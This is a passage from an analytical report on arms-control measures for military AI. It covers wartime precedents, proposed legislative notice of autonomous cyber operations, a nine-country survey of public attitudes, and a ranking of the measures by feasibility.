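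The Second World War offers a more hopeful case, because Britain and Germany never used poison gas on each other even while bombing each other's cities. Scharre and Lamberth, drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling, explain this partly by the simplicity of "no gas", which left nothing to argue about. "Bomb only military targets" was a matter of degree, and bombing was too inaccurate for crews to follow it. On 24 August 1940 several German crews got lost and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin, and Germany answered with the Blitz. Incident notices are meant to explain accidents like this, though a hotline might not have helped in 1940, because Churchill would have had little reason to believe Hitler.

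The rule "a person chooses every target" is closer to the simplicity of "no gas" than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". But violations would be harder to detect than with gas, because soldiers know when someone has gassed them but cannot tell whether a person or a program chose to fire at them.

Scharre and Lamberth also find that an agreement's legal status had little or no effect on its success. States broke binding treaties on gas and bombing, while members of the informal Australia Group have generally kept to its limits on exporting materials for chemical and biological weapons. In war, fear that the enemy would respond in kind mattered more than legal status. Whether the CCW's next text is a treaty may therefore matter less than how it is worded. A treaty would still be useful for setting up a body to hold sealed records, because few states would fund or trust such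 a body without one.

### Enforcement at home

A government may also obey a rule because its own legislature would find out if it didn't. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, propose that governments notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising certain autonomous cyber operations. The duty would cover offensive systems that can act without human approval of each engagement and could affect civilian infrastructure, but not purely defensive tools.

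The notice would confirm that officials had established who deployed and commanded the system and had assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate. It would also describe the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects. Because a government can easily write a reassuring notice, the committee could question the technical reviewers in a closed session, where a false story is harder to keep up. Malik and colleagues say they know of no direct test of this idea.

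A comparison of oversight bodies in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that give committees access to secrets often exclude current operations. Australia's committee may not review particular operations, and Britain's generally may not examine one until the prime minister agrees that it is over. The exception is the pair of American intelligence committees, and only for covert action, not for operations that the military runs under its own authority.

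For those military operations, Malik and colleagues describe only quarterly briefings to Congress. They overlook section 395 of Title 10, a separate American law that requires written notice of sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours. The American gap is therefore narrower than they suggest, although the 48 hours start from the operation, whereas their deadline starts from the authorisation, which may come much earlier.

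They point to Canada as a model for reform. A minister there can block the review of a current operation but must give reasons and lift the block when the operation ends. They would add a duty to notify the committee at the start. They note that if this duty applied only after officials had formally found that a system met the criteria, a government could avoid it by never making the finding. The law should therefore tie the duty to the authorisation itself.

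A government can adopt this measure without other countries' agreement, but its rivals may have nothing similar. Malik and colleagues note that no Chinese institution has a comparable mandate. A closed committee can also do little unless a government fears what voters would think, and the evidence on that is mixed.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three did not involve lethal force: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt communications. The other three were finding targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and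 operating a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

That last system, which kills by itself, was the least popular use in all nine countries, but its average rating fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in Britain (3.89). The question described a defensive system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive one would have met more opposition from people who object to such weapons on principle.

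General enthusiasm for AI was the best predictor of people's answers. Each extra point on a scale of AI's perceived benefits to society was associated with 0.45 points more support across the six uses, and each extra point of hawkishness with 0.17 points more. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no association with the overall score (−0.01). It was associated with lower support for the system that kills without human intervention, but much less strongly than perceived benefits were with higher support. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI, perhaps because they feared that rivals would use it.

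The survey measured these associations only once, before the Iran war began in February, and people in China may have been cautious in their answers. Respondents also weren't asked whether they would vote against a government that broke a promise of human control. People clearly prefer that a human decide, but the preference seems too mild to do a government much political damage in wartime, when voters may become more hawkish.

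### The measures in order of feasibility

The ranking below is based on whether states would agree to a measure, whether others could check compliance, and whether a state would benefit from breaking it. The order is a judgment, and adjacent measures could easily swap places.

| Rank | Measure | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human decides on any use of nuclear weapons | Several nuclear powers have already promised it, and few leaders want to give up the decision. Rivals cannot check it, but breaking it would gain a state very little. |
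| 2 | Short notices of AI incidents | Washington and Beijing have agreed on a channel, and a sender usually benefits from explaining an accident. Companies must first tell their own governments. |
| 3 | Preserving evidence and notifying the suspected state after a cyberattack | The victim can do both cheaply and in secret. A guilty suspect, however, gains by destroying its logs. |
| 4 | Notice to legislatures of autonomous cyber operations | No foreign government has to agree, but most countries would have to change their secrecy laws, and rivals may have no equivalent. |
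| 5 | Human approval of planned strikes, with sealed records | Waiting costs little and the equipment is cheap. States would still have to trust an outside body, and the scheme is untested. |
| 6 | Outside review of the evidence before retaliation | An air strike during the pause would be obvious, but intelligence services would have to reveal secrets while the public demanded action. |
| 7 | Human approval of every target in fast combat between major powers | An army could gain a great deal by cheating and might not be caught. The submarine rules failed under similar pressure. |
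| 8 | Full reports on AI capabilities, with limits on development | Proof could expose a state's weaknesses, a secret site could escape monitoring, and the gain from cheating might be decisive. |

The nuclear rule ranks first only in its narrow form. It would drop to about fifth if it also required people to check the warnings and advice that reach a leader. This is because AI may be useful in that work and, as Scharre and Lamberth note, a rival probably could not observe how a state used it.

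Sealed records could rank higher if two rivals tried them in peacetime. Ardania and Belmark could each deposit fingerprints of the records from a few exercises with a neutral laboratory, then open some of those records, chosen at random. They would learn how often records go missing by accident, which they need to know before they can treat a missing record as a sign of cheating.
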